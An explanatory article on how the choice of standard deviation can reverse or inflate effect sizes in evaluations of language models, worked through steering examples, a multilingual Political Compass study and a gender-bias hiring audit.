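# How the choice of standard deviation changes effect sizes in tests of AI behaviour

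## What an effect size divides by, and what that can change

An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is, not how confident we can be that it exists. In tests of AI behaviour, the difference is usually between a language model's scores in its ordinary state and its scores under an intervention, such as a new prompt, a changed setting or an edit to its internal workings. The most common effect size for this comparison is the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by a standard deviation. Researchers can choose from several standard deviations when comparing two conditions, and their choice can change which of two interventions looks stronger.

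The standard deviation (SD), or spread, measures how far scores typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the average divided by the number of scores minus one. For example, three outputs that score 2, 3 and 4 have an average of 3. The squared distances are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Dividing by two, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 1, so the SD is also 1. The raw difference is the treated average minus the baseline average, in the units of the original score.

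Researchers divide the raw difference by a standard deviation to remove the units of measurement. This lets them compare, for example, a study that uses 7-point scales with one that uses 9-point scales, as Lakens (2013) describes in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. The effect size then depends on the standard deviation as well as the difference. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, imagine two studies that use the same instrument and find the same 10-point difference. If the standard deviation is 2, the effect size is 5, and if it is 1, the effect size is 10. They write that convenience sampling, strict eligibility rules, scales with a floor or ceiling, and small samples can all distort a sample's standard deviation. An intervention may also change it.

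### The choice of standardizer

Suppose researchers score a model's outputs for warmth, and baseline scores average 3 with an SD of 1. They then try two methods of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Method A raises the average to 5 and the SD to 2.5. Method B raises the average to 4.5 and leaves the SD at 1. The raw differences from baseline are 2 for A and 1.5 for B.

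An effect size is the raw difference divided by a standardizer. In the table, s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the baseline and treated scores, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of scores in each condition. In this example, n₀ and n₁ are equal and large.

| Standardizer | Formula | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline spread | s₀ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Treated spread | s₁ | 0.8 | 1.5 |
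| Pooled spread | √{[(n₀ − 1)s₀² + (n₁ − 1)s₁²] / (n₀ + n₁ − 2)} | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Simple average of the spreads | (s₀ + s₁) / 2 | 1.14 | 1.5 |

A wins on the first row and loses on the other three. B's figure never moves, since B left the spread alone.

Glass's delta divides the difference in means by the baseline SD. The tutorial *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* justifies this choice on the grounds that a treatment's influence on variation should not affect the estimate of its effect. Cohen's d in its usual form divides by the pooled SD, and current AI research uses it. For example, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, divides by the SD pooled across its two feedback conditions. Hedges' g corrects an upward bias in small samples by multiplying Cohen's d by roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total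 number of scores. The correction reduces d by about 4% with 20 scores and hardly matters with a few hundred.

These names don't always identify the calculation. Lakens complains that researchers write "Cohen's d" whichever way they calculated it. Even "average" is ambiguous. Lakens averages the two SDs, as in the last row of the table, while the online guide *Mean Differences* averages the two variances and then takes the square root. Both label the result d with the subscript "av", but for method A the first calculation gives 1.14 and the second gives 1.05. For comparing two independent groups, Delacre, Lakens and colleagues prefer averaging the variances, with a small-sample correction, in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*. The square root of the average variance equals the pooled SD when the groups are the same size, but can differ from it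 when they are not.

The choice of standard deviation also changes effect sizes in real data. *Standardized Differences*, a guide to a package for the statistical language R, compares the fuel economy of two groups of cars. The effect size is −1.48 when the difference is divided by the pooled standard deviation, −1.41 without pooling, and −1.10 when it is divided by the standard deviation of one group alone. The last figure also includes a small-sample adjustment.

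### Paired changes

Many AI tests put the same prompts to the model with and without the intervention. Each prompt then yields a change, and one can divide the average change by the spread of the changes:

s_change = √(s₀² + s₁² − 2ρs₀s₁)

Here ρ is the correlation between a prompt's baseline score and its treated score. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that prompts that scored high before treatment still score high after it. As ρ rises, the spread of the changes shrinks, so the effect size grows even though the average baseline and treated scores do not change.

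Lakens gives an example with ten made-up ratings for each of two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. If different people rated the two films, dividing the difference in averages by the pooled standard deviation (SD) gives an effect size of 1.13. If the same ten people rated both, the correlation between their ratings is 0.726, and dividing by the SD of the changes gives a paired effect size of 1.50. In *Mean Differences*, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.95 while keeping the averages and SDs the same increases the paired effect size from 0.31 to 1.24. The effect size that divides by the baseline SD stays at 0.40.

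Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, treat the paired effect size as a different kind of quantity, a ratio of signal to noise. They discuss two interventions that each raise the average by 3.0 points from a baseline with a standard deviation of 6.05. Dividing by that standard deviation gives both an effect of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes gives 11.62 for one, where nearly everyone changed by the same amount, and 0.25 for the other, where the changes varied widely. A paired effect of 11.62 is evidence of a very consistent change rather than a huge one, so comparing it with the other rows of the table is a mistake.

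For the steering methods, if the correlation is 0.5 in both comparisons, the effect size is 0.92 for A and 1.5 for B. If the correlation is 0.9 for A and zero for B, the values are 1.21 and 1.06, so A again has the larger effect size.

### Spread across what?

Scores vary between repeated answers to one prompt, between prompts, between models, and between the people in a trial. Each kind of variation has its own standard deviation, and an effect size can divide the same raw difference by any of them.

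*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's scores into prediction variance, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question, and data variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance into three parts, with separate terms for the test item, the alteration of the prompt and the run.

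Suppose the baseline SD of 1 in the steering example combines an SD of 0.8 between the prompts' average scores and an SD of 0.6 between repeated answers to the same prompt. (Variances add, so 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.) Method B's raw difference of 1.5 is then an effect size of 1.5 when divided by the total SD, about 1.9 when divided by the SD between prompts, and 2.5 when divided by the SD within a prompt. *Alternative formulas for the standardized mean difference* (Pustejovsky, 2016) describes the same three options for trials that randomize whole clusters, such as schools, where the difference can be divided by the SD within clusters, the SD between clusters or the total SD.

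Dividing by the run-to-run spread, the SD of a test's overall score across repeated runs on the same model, gives much larger effect sizes. If the warmth test has 100 prompts and the answers vary independently, the SD of a run's average is only 0.6/√100 = 0.06, and B's effect size becomes 25. With 400 prompts it would be 50, although the steering would not change any output more. Wang points out that some evaluations report the spread across runs as their only measure of noise, which leaves out the variation between questions.

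How much each source of variation contributes depends on the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark on which three AI models acted as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions within a subject category accounted for 72.2%. These shares describe uncertainty in the benchmark's average rather than the spread of single scores, so they cannot be used directly in a standardizer. They are still a good reason to distrust an "SD" in a results table that doesn't state which variation it includes. Some sources of variation may not belong in a measure of spread at all. Messing, for example, treats temperature,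 which controls how random a model's word choices are, as a fixed "dose".

### When the order reverses

A short calculation explains the flip between methods A and B. If an intervention's effect divided by the baseline standard deviation is d, and the treated standard deviation is r times the baseline one, then the effect divided by the treated standard deviation is d/r. The natural logarithm of r is the log variability ratio, which is zero when the standard deviation has not changed.

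Take two interventions with positive effects. A leads on baseline spread if d_A/d_B is greater than 1. A trails on treated spread if d_A/r_A is less than d_B/r_B, which rearranges to d_A/d_B being less than r_A/r_B. Both hold when

1 < d_A/d_B < r_A/r_B

The order reverses whenever d_A/d_B, the ratio of the baseline-spread effects, lies between 1 and r_A/r_B, whichever intervention leads at first. In the example, d_A/d_B is 2.0/1.5, or 1.33, and r_A/r_B is 2.5, so the order reverses. If both interventions multiply the spread by the same factor, the order cannot reverse, however large the factor is.

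For pooled spread with equal groups, the effect is d/√[(1 + r²)/2], and the condition becomes

1 < d_A/d_B < √[(1 + r_A²)/(1 + r_B²)]

Pooling lowers the upper limit from 2.5 to 1.90. It always narrows the window, because the untreated scores supply half of the variance. If method A had raised the average to 6.3, its effect size would be 3.3 using the baseline standard deviation. Its effect size would still be lower than B's using the treated standard deviation (1.32 versus 1.5), but higher using the pooled one (1.73 versus 1.5).

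When the groups differ in size, the pooled effect also depends on their relative sizes, which have nothing to do with the model. If w is the treated group's share of the weight, (n₁ − 1)/(n₀ + n₁ − 2), the pooled effect is d/√(1 − w + wr²), and the upper limit of the window is the ratio of A's square root to B's. With equal groups, A's pooled effect is 1.05. With 1,000 baseline outputs and 100 steered ones, it rises to 1.65 and exceeds B's, although the steering is the same and the researchers have only collected more baseline outputs. Delacre and colleagues object to pooling unequal variances because the effect shrinks when the larger group has the larger variance and grows when the larger group has the smaller one.

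These reversals can occur only when the two interventions have different standardizers. A and B share a baseline, so dividing by the baseline standard deviation, or by any other common standardizer, keeps them in the order of their raw differences. Pustejovsky suggests pooling the variance across all groups when a study compares several treatments with one control. With three groups of equal size, that gives a standard deviation of 1.66 and effect sizes of 1.21 for A and 0.90 for B. Two interventions tested on different questionnaires have no shared baseline, so even dividing by the baseline standard deviation can put them in a different order from their raw differences.

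When the rank order of two effects reverses, the gap between them also changes sign. A minus B is +0.5 using the baseline SD and −0.7 using the treated SD. The choice of SD can also change how an effect is labelled. By a convention that Lakens calls arbitrary, 0.2 is "small", 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large". If an intervention raises the average from 3 to 3.6 and the SD from 1 to 2.5, dividing by the baseline SD gives a medium effect of 0.6, while dividing by the treated SD gives a small effect of 0.24.

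The choice of SD can also change the sign of an average over several effects if they point in different directions. For example, an intervention might raise the score on one question by 2 points and increase its SD from 1 to 2.5, while lowering the score on another by 1.5 points and leaving its SD at 1. Dividing by the baseline SD gives effects of +2.0 and −1.5, which average +0.25. Dividing by the treated SD gives +0.8 and −1.5, which average −0.35. The intervention therefore appears to raise scores overall when the baseline SD is used, and to lower them when the treated SD is used.

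The choice of standard deviation can't change the sign of a single effect size. Standard deviations used as divisors are always positive, so if the treated average is higher than the baseline average, the effect size is positive whichever one is used. For the same reason, an average over effects that all have the same sign keeps that sign.

### What the spread does to the outputs

The change in spread is part of an intervention's effect on a model, rather than a nuisance to remove by choosing the right denominator. If scores follow a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape, their average and SD determine the share of outputs in any range.

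| Share of outputs | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 8 | almost none | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Below the old average of 3 | 50% | 21% | 7% |

If outputs scoring above 8 are unacceptable, method A produces an unacceptable output about one time in nine and method B about one time in 4,300, even though their averages differ by only half a point. About a fifth of A's outputs are colder than the baseline average, three times B's share. A randomly chosen steered output scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline output 77% of the time for A and 86% of the time for B.

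If the outputs are normally distributed, the first two effect sizes in the earlier table can be read as percentages. Dividing by the baseline spread gives 2.0, which means A's new average is above about 98% of the old outputs. Dividing by the treated spread gives 0.8, which means the old average is above about 21% of A's new outputs. Both percentages are correct for the same steering method, but they measure different things. The pooled figure of 1.05 can't be read this way, because no actual set of outputs has a spread of 1.90.

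The percentages are accurate only if the assumed curve fits the data. For the car data, *Standardized Differences* reports that the two groups overlap by 46% if both are assumed to follow normal curves with equal variances, and by 69% without that assumption. Rating scales make the problem worse because they have fixed limits. On a scale that stops at 7, no output can score above 8, and method A's highest outputs would cluster at 7, which would lower both the average and the spread.

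## A political questionnaire given in English and Spanish

Researchers often place language models on a political map by giving them a questionnaire written for people. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's position depends on the language of the questions. They gave the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements, to five models in English, Spanish and French. The models were three successive generations from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large.

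A model answers each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eighteen statements count towards an economic score, 43 towards a social score, and one towards neither. A lower economic score is further left, and a lower social score is more libertarian. The researchers sent each statement in a separate call, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They ran the questionnaire four times for each model and language, at a temperature of 0.5, which lets the answers vary between runs.

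English can serve as the baseline and Spanish as the treatment. All five models scored left of centre on the economic axis in both languages. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further right than in English, and Mistral Large scored 1.719 points further left. The other three models' scores changed by less than 0.1 points.

### Which model moved more?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues report the variance of each model's score across four runs in each language, but they do not divide each model's shift by its English or Spanish SD. The effect sizes below are new calculations from their reported shifts and variances. The baseline SD comes from a model's four English scores, and the treated SD comes from its four Spanish scores.

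| Model | Economic shift | Run variance, English | Run variance, Spanish | Effect, baseline spread | Effect, treated spread | Effect, pooled spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | 0.077 | 0.493 | +7.7 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | 0.141 | 0.000 | −0.17 | undefined | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | 0.171 | 0.141 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | 0.483 | 0.066 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
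| Mistral Large | −1.719 | 0.062 | 0.004 | −6.9 | −27.2 | −9.5 |
| Simple average | +0.05 | | | +0.07 | undefined | −1.2 |

GPT-3.5's scores in English had a variance of 0.077, or an SD of 0.277, so the shift of 2.125 between languages is 7.7 English SDs. Its scores varied much more in Spanish, the treated condition, with an SD of 0.70, so the same shift is only 3.0 Spanish SDs. Mistral's scores varied much less in Spanish than in English, so its effect grows from 6.9 English SDs to about 27 Spanish SDs.

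Ignoring direction, GPT-3.5 therefore has the larger effect size when the baseline standard deviation is used, and Mistral has the larger one when the treated or pooled standard deviation is used. The baseline effect sizes differ by a factor of only 1.11, while the changes in spread differ by a factor of about 10, so the condition for a reversal is easily met. Mistral's effect size of 27 mostly reflects how consistently it answered in Spanish. It moved fewer points on the questionnaire's scale than GPT-3.5 did.

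The order of the two models' effect sizes also reverses on the social axis, where GPT-4o moved 1.462 points in the libertarian direction and Mistral moved 1.205. GPT-4o's variance across runs rose from 0.030 to 0.089, while Mistral's fell from 0.144 to 0.029. GPT-4o therefore has the larger effect when the shift is divided by the baseline standard deviation (8.4 against 3.2), but Mistral does when it is divided by the treated one (7.1 against 4.9). With the pooled standard deviation, GPT-4o's effect is again larger, at 6.0 against 4.1. Pooling thus gives the baseline order on this axis and the treated order on the other.

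### Left or right on average?

The simple average of Spanish's effects on the five models' economic positions is +0.07 in baseline SDs, a slight move to the right. In pooled SDs it is −1.2, a move to the left. Pooling roughly halves GPT-3.5's rightward effect and increases Mistral's leftward one, and the other three models contribute almost nothing.

The positive average on baseline spread is fragile, because it would have been negative too if Mistral's English variance had been 0.055 instead of 0.062. The French results are a better demonstration because none of their averages is so close to zero. GPT-3.5 moved 4.781 points to the right in French, and its run variance rose to 0.760. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral moved 0.9 to 1.8 points to the left, and all three varied less than in English. The average effect in French is +1.15 on baseline spread, −1.46 on pooled spread and −4.3 on treated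 spread.

Both signs are arithmetically correct, but neither describes the five models well, because they moved in different directions. The raw average is slightly positive in both languages, at +0.05 points in Spanish and +0.22 in French. On the social axis, the average Spanish effect is negative (between −2.4 and −3.0) with all three standardizers, because four of the five models moved the same way.

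### A spread of zero

The paper reports the variance of GPT-4o's economic scores in Spanish as 0.000. If that is a tiny number rounded down, dividing a shift of only 0.062 by the Spanish standard deviation could give a very large effect size. If the variance is exactly zero, the effect size is undefined.

The printed variance of 0.000 means that GPT-4o got exactly the same score in all four Spanish runs. An earlier version of the study, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), lists the points for every answer. They are whole numbers, and the economic score is their sum divided by 8, plus a constant, so a run's score can change only in steps of 0.125. The smallest possible variance above zero occurs when three runs agree and the fourth is one step away. That variance is 0.0039, which would round to 0.004. If one run had been a single step to the right or left,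 GPT-4o's effect size would have been −0.5 or −1.5.

Mistral's printed variance of 0.004 matches that smallest possible value. Three of its Spanish runs must have had the same score, and the fourth differed by one step, the smallest difference the test can register. The exact standard deviation of the Spanish runs is 0.0625, which makes the effect 27.5 instead of the 27.2 calculated from the rounded variance. This is the largest effect in the table, but it would have been undefined as well if the fourth run had matched the other three.

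The other SDs also reflect these steps in the score. Changing one answer from "disagree" to "agree" on an economic statement moves the score by 0.5 to 1 point, depending on the statement, so GPT-3.5's Spanish SD of 0.70 could come from varying answers to just a few statements.

### Spread between models or between runs?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues do standardize the Spanish shifts, in two other ways. They first divide by the SD of the five models' English positions, which is 0.501 on the economic axis and 0.893 on the social axis. They then divide by run-to-run noise, the SD of the Spanish–English shift across the four runs, pooled over the models. That is 0.630 on the economic axis and 0.330 on the social axis. These are their results for the four largest shifts:

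| Shift from English to Spanish | Raw difference | Divided by spread between models | Divided by run-to-run noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, economic | +2.125 | +4.24 | +3.38 |
| Mistral Large, economic | −1.719 | −3.43 | −2.73 |
| GPT-4o, social | −1.462 | −1.64 | −4.44 |
| Mistral Large, social | −1.205 | −1.35 | −3.66 |

The two economic shifts rank first when the shifts are divided by the spread between models, and the two social shifts rank first when they are divided by run-to-run noise. The five models share one divisor on each axis, so changing the divisor cannot alter their order on that axis or the sign of their average shift.

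The choice of standard deviation can change which of two shifts has the larger effect size only when one is on the economic axis and the other is on the social axis. The economic shift has the larger effect size if the ratio of its raw size to the social shift's is greater than the ratio of the economic standard deviation to the social one. The ratio of standard deviations is 0.56 for the spread between models and 1.91 for run-to-run noise. GPT-3.5's raw economic shift is 1.45 times GPT-4o's raw social shift, so its effect size is larger when both are divided by the spread between models and smaller when both are divided by run-to-run noise.

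The order in the last column also depends on how the researchers matched the runs. To get an SD for the shift, they subtracted English run 1 from Spanish run 1, and so on for each pair. But runs with the same number are unrelated, because every statement went to the model in a fresh call. Wang points out that such repeated answers are interchangeable, so adding the two languages' variances is more accurate than relying on one arbitrary matching. With the printed run variances, this changes the economic divisor from 0.630 to 0.57 and the social one from 0.330 to 0.46. GPT-3.5's economic shift then comes first at 3.7, followed by GPT-4o's social shift at 3.2, Mistral's economic shift at 3.0 and its social shift at 2.6, so the claim that the social shifts are larger relative to noise no longer holds.

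The spread between models has a different weakness because it depends on which models the researchers chose. GPT-3.5 was much less libertarian than the others in English, so it accounts for much of the spread on the social axis. Without it, the SD of the English positions falls from 0.893 to 0.43 on the social axis and rises from 0.501 to 0.58 on the economic axis. GPT-4o's social shift then has an effect size of 3.4 and Mistral's economic shift has one of 3.0, which reverses their order in the table.

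Dividing by the spread between models shows whether a change of language moves a model as far as models typically differ from one another, which is useful when comparing models. Dividing by run-to-run noise shows whether the shift would stand out if someone gave the questionnaire once in each language. Hopkins and Rowlands (2024), in *Misuse of Standardization to Meta-analyze Differences in Means*, recommend dividing by the spread between subjects, usually with measurement error removed. If the models are the subjects and run-to-run variation is the measurement error, this means using the spread between models. Removing the run-to-run variation lowers that spread only a little, to about 0.45 and 0.88.

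Run-to-run noise is also a poor measure of size because it depends on the temperature setting. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. With no assigned political identity, Mistral still moved 1.750 points to the left in Spanish, almost the same as in the later version. Dividing by the tiny run-to-run spread at temperature zero could give an almost unlimited effect size for the same movement.

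That version also gave the models political identities, such as a supporter of Argentina's libertarian movement. GPT-3.5's English economic scores had an SD of about 3.2 across the six conditions (five identities and a neutral prompt). Under the neutral prompt, switching to Spanish shifted its score by 1.292 points, or 0.4 of that SD. By this measure, switching to Spanish changes GPT-3.5's answers far less than giving it a political identity does.

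The ratio of the SD between models to the SD between repeated runs of the same model varies by measure, so no fixed factor converts one to the other. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which tested models on creative writing tasks, attributes 41% of the variance in originality to the choice of model and 11% to repeated runs. For fluency, the volume of ideas, the shares are 51% and 34%. The SD between models is therefore about 1.9 to 2.0 times the run-to-run SD for originality and about 1.2 times for fluency. In the political data, the ratio is 0.8 on the economic axis and 2.7 on the social axis, using the political study's own divisors.

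One can also avoid using a standardizer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count how often two models swap order when the language changes. Switching from English to Spanish reverses the order of four of the ten pairs on each axis, although some of those models had scores so close that their order could change from run to run.

### Four runs and one set of questions

Four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. According to a table from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, the true SD could plausibly be 0.52 to 6.29 times the measured one with three values, and 0.60 to 2.87 times with five. The same method gives 0.57 to 3.73 for four values. Even if the raw shifts were exact, the effect size calculated from the baseline SD could then be anywhere from about 2 to 13.5 for GPT-3.5, and from about 2 to 12 for Mistral. The difference between their estimates, 7.7 and 6.9, is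 meaningless given that uncertainty, and the change in spread between languages is uncertain too. These ranges assume normally distributed scores, which is doubtful for scores that move in steps.

The same four runs may allow better estimates. Wang recommends measuring how much the answers to each question vary and combining those variances, instead of comparing only the total scores. In a simulation with 100 yes-or-no questions and five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues plan to release their data, which would allow the question-by-question calculation. Rounding matters much less, because it cannot change the order of GPT-3.5 and Mistral on any of the three spreads, or the sign of the averages.

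Run-to-run spread leaves out the choice of questions, which is a more serious limit. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the effect of that choice by repeatedly drawing new sets of statements from the original ones, with some statements repeated and others left out. GPT-3.5's economic shift ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 points in the middle 95% of the results, and Mistral's from −2.9 to −0.7. The sizes of these shifts overlap so much that we cannot tell which model moved more, even from the raw data.

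People who use the Political Compass usually want to know about a model's politics, so the wording of the statements should not matter much, even though the questionnaire is fixed and not a random sample of questions. Wang accepts that run-to-run noise is enough when only a specific set of questions matters. The researchers checked whether wording mattered by translating each version of the questionnaire into German and back, which reworded most of the statements.

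With the change of wording, GPT-3.5's shift fell from +2.125 points, or 7.7 baseline SDs, to −0.031. Mistral's shift was −1.562, close to the original −1.719. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had barely moved before, moved left by between 1.0 and 1.9 points. All five shifts were now negative, averaging −1.2 points, so the average effect is negative whichever standard deviation is used.

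## A gender-bias audit measured against human differences

Some audits of gender bias compare a model's effect size with one from a study of people. Choi, Ahn and colleagues did this with a personality questionnaire in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026). They told the model to act as a hiring manager who had decided to hire "Candidate A" and to rate the candidate on 100 statements. The prompt gave the candidate's sex and no other details, and only the sex and the matching pronouns differed between conditions. The researchers included the hiring decision because evidence of competence usually makes people rely less on stereotypes.

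The audit covered three models it classed as English-centric (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three developed for East Asian use (DeepSeek, Syn-Pro and HyperCLOVA X). Each model completed the questionnaire in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, 400 times for a woman and 400 times for a man in each language. The order of the statements and the meaning of each number on the answer scale changed at random between runs, so that a model's preference for a familiar number would not always produce the same answer.

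The questionnaire, the HEXACO-100, measures six personality traits. The largest gender differences were in Emotionality, which has 16 statements about fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. A run's score is its average answer to those statements, on a scale the researchers converted to 1–5. Their effect size, which they call Cohen's d, is the women's average minus the men's, divided by the simple average of the two SDs.

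The largest effect size was 2.04, for Claude in Korean. The Korean human figure is 0.41, so Choi and colleagues describe Claude's effect as five times the local baseline. The human figures come from a 2020 study by Lee and Ashton, the psychologists who developed the questionnaire. The study used data from 347,192 people in 48 countries.

Choosing between the women's standard deviation (SD) and the men's hardly changes the effect size here. Claude's Korean scores had an SD of 0.206 for women and 0.196 for men, which give effect sizes of 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. The spread also differs across models and languages, and between models and people, and those differences matter much more.

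### The gap in points

Choi and colleagues also publish the average SD for each model and language. Multiplying this SD by the effect size gives the raw difference between the sexes in points. The table shows that difference, with the published effect size in brackets.

| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.41 (1.49) | 0.41 (2.04) | 0.53 (1.72) | 0.36 (1.52) |
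| GPT | 0.43 (1.76) | 0.23 (0.93) | 0.42 (1.47) | 0.35 (1.35) |
| Gemini | 0.17 (0.80) | 0.12 (0.64) | 0.24 (0.69) | 0.23 (0.81) |
| DeepSeek | 0.03 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.26) | 0.21 (0.52) | 0.03 (0.11) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.06 (0.19) | 0.07 (0.22) | 0.21 (0.54) | 0.10 (0.32) |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.18) |

Claude in Korean has the largest effect size, but Claude in Japanese has the largest gap, by about 0.12 points. That lead is far more than chance would explain with 400 runs per sex. The gaps for GPT in English, GPT in Japanese and Claude in English are within 0.02 points of the gap for Claude in Korean, too close to rank. The models answered on a six-point scale before the conversion, so a gap of 0.41 is about half a step per statement.

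Claude's results in English and Korean are relevant to the paper's claim that prompting in another language can amplify stereotypes. The effect size rises from 1.49 in English to 2.04 in Korean because the spread falls from 0.279 to 0.201, while the gap stays at 0.41 points. GPT's gap is nearly half as large in Korean as in English. Japanese is the only language in which Claude's gap is larger than in English. It is also the only one without an official version of the questionnaire for rating someone else, so the researchers adapted the Japanese self-report version.

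A one-point difference in Korean may not mean the same as a one-point difference in English. Thielmann, Akrami and colleagues tested this on 30,484 people in *The HEXACO–100 Across 16 Languages* (2020). They found that the questions relate to the underlying traits in much the same way across languages, but that average scores are not fully comparable. This is a smaller problem for gaps between men and women than for averages, because if a translation raises everyone's answers by the same amount, the increase cancels when the men's average is subtracted from the women's. However, the study tested people, and a model may respond differently to a translation.

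The contrast between the two groups of models remains when gaps are measured in points instead of standard deviations. The English-centric models have an average effect size of 1.27 and the East Asian ones 0.24, a ratio of 5.4. Their average gaps are 0.33 and 0.08 points, a ratio of about 4.1. Gemini also stays below Claude and GPT in every language. Choi and colleagues suggest that Gemini's low effect sizes may partly reflect its narrow range of answers, but its average spread (0.258) is the same as GPT's and almost the same as Claude's.

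### Spread across people

The human effect sizes are differences divided by the standard deviation across people, some of whom are much more emotional than others. For the models, the divisor is the standard deviation across repeated descriptions of one abstract candidate. This second standard deviation includes no variation between people, and a lower sampling temperature would probably shrink it further.

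Suppose a model, told only a candidate's sex, always gave the exact average Emotionality of Korean women or men. It would not exaggerate the difference between them, but if its answers varied only slightly around those averages, its effect size would be enormous. As with Mistral on the political questionnaire, a large effect size can come from consistent answers.

To compare the models with people, one can divide both gaps by the human standard deviation (SD). Lee and Ashton found an effect of 0.98 for people in the United States. Claude's gap in Korean is 0.411 points, so its effect is smaller than theirs if the human SD is above 0.42 points (0.411/0.98).

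The human SD is much larger. Lee and Ashton (2016), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, report that SDs for the six trait scales are typically around 0.60. Dividing Claude's gap by 0.60 gives an effect size of 0.68, which is 1.7 times the Korean human figure and about 70% of the American one.

The SD of 0.60 is a little too high here, because it includes the difference between women and men, while the human effect sizes use the spread within each sex. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* gives separate SDs for Emotionality, 0.56 for women and 0.49 for men. Dividing by their average, 0.525, gives Claude an effect of 0.78, which is 1.9 times the Korean human figure. The next table uses 0.60 for the lower end of each range and 0.525 for the upper end.

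| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude | 0.69–0.79 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60–0.68 |
| GPT | 0.72–0.82 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Gemini | 0.28–0.32 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.39–0.44 |

The human figures are for the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. With the published effect sizes, the English-centric models exceed the human figure in 11 of 12 cases. When the effect sizes are recalculated with the human SD, the models exceed it in three cases if that SD is 0.60 and in six if it is 0.525, though in three of those six the difference is 0.03 or less. Claude in Korean and Japanese and GPT in Japanese exceed the human figure with either SD.

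Neither of these SDs comes from a Korean sample, and the spread among Koreans may be different. But the Korean SD would have to be about 0.20, a third of Lee and Ashton's figure, for Claude's gap to be five times the Korean one, and about 1.0 for the two gaps to be equal. Claude therefore probably exaggerates the difference that Koreans report, by a factor closer to two than to five.

Using the human standard deviation also changes two of the paper's other results. Choi and colleagues find that the models' effect sizes span a range 2.5 times as wide as the range across countries, which runs from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. After the change, the models' range is only 1.1 to 1.2 times as wide, and no model exceeds Argentina in any language, whereas seven of the published effect sizes did. The finding that East Asian models understate the human difference becomes stronger, since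 all 12 of their effect sizes are now below South Korea's, up from ten.

Syn-Pro in Japanese was the paper's main example of a model that matches people, with an effect size of 0.54 against 0.47 for people. After conversion, the model's effect falls to between 0.35 and 0.40. If the SD is 0.60, the human figure is just outside the converted confidence interval, so the model no longer counts as a match by the paper's rule.

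### Repeated answers from people

One can also make the comparison the other way round, by dividing the human gap by the spread of one person's repeated scores. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people complete the questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The correlation between their two Emotionality scores was 0.88. With an SD of 0.60 across people, this implies that one person's scores typically vary by

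0.60 × √(1 − 0.88) = 0.21 points

This spread is almost the same as Claude's 0.20 in Korean. Dividing the Korean human gap by it gives an effect size of about 1.2 instead of 0.41, and the American effect size becomes 2.8. Claude's effect size of 2.04 is again about 1.7 times the Korean figure and below the American one.

The published effect size of 2.04 measures how reliably Claude rates the woman as more emotional. Choi and colleagues report that she scored higher in 92.8% of runs, close to the 93% that an effect size that large implies for normally distributed scores. By the same calculation, a randomly chosen Korean woman scores higher than a randomly chosen Korean man 61% of the time. An employer who gets a single rating from Claude for each candidate might reasonably care about the 93%, but the effect size does not mean that Claude's ratings put the sexes five times as far apart as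 they are.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the models rated someone else, while the people in the human data described themselves, and they present the comparison as one of magnitude only. Lee and Ashton's student data suggest that this mismatch matters little on its own, since the gender difference in Emotionality was 1.23 when students described themselves and 1.28 when someone close to them did. But those observers had known the students for five years on average, while the models were given only the candidate's sex. A closer human comparison would have many Koreans rate the same anonymous candidate.

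### Single answers and average scores

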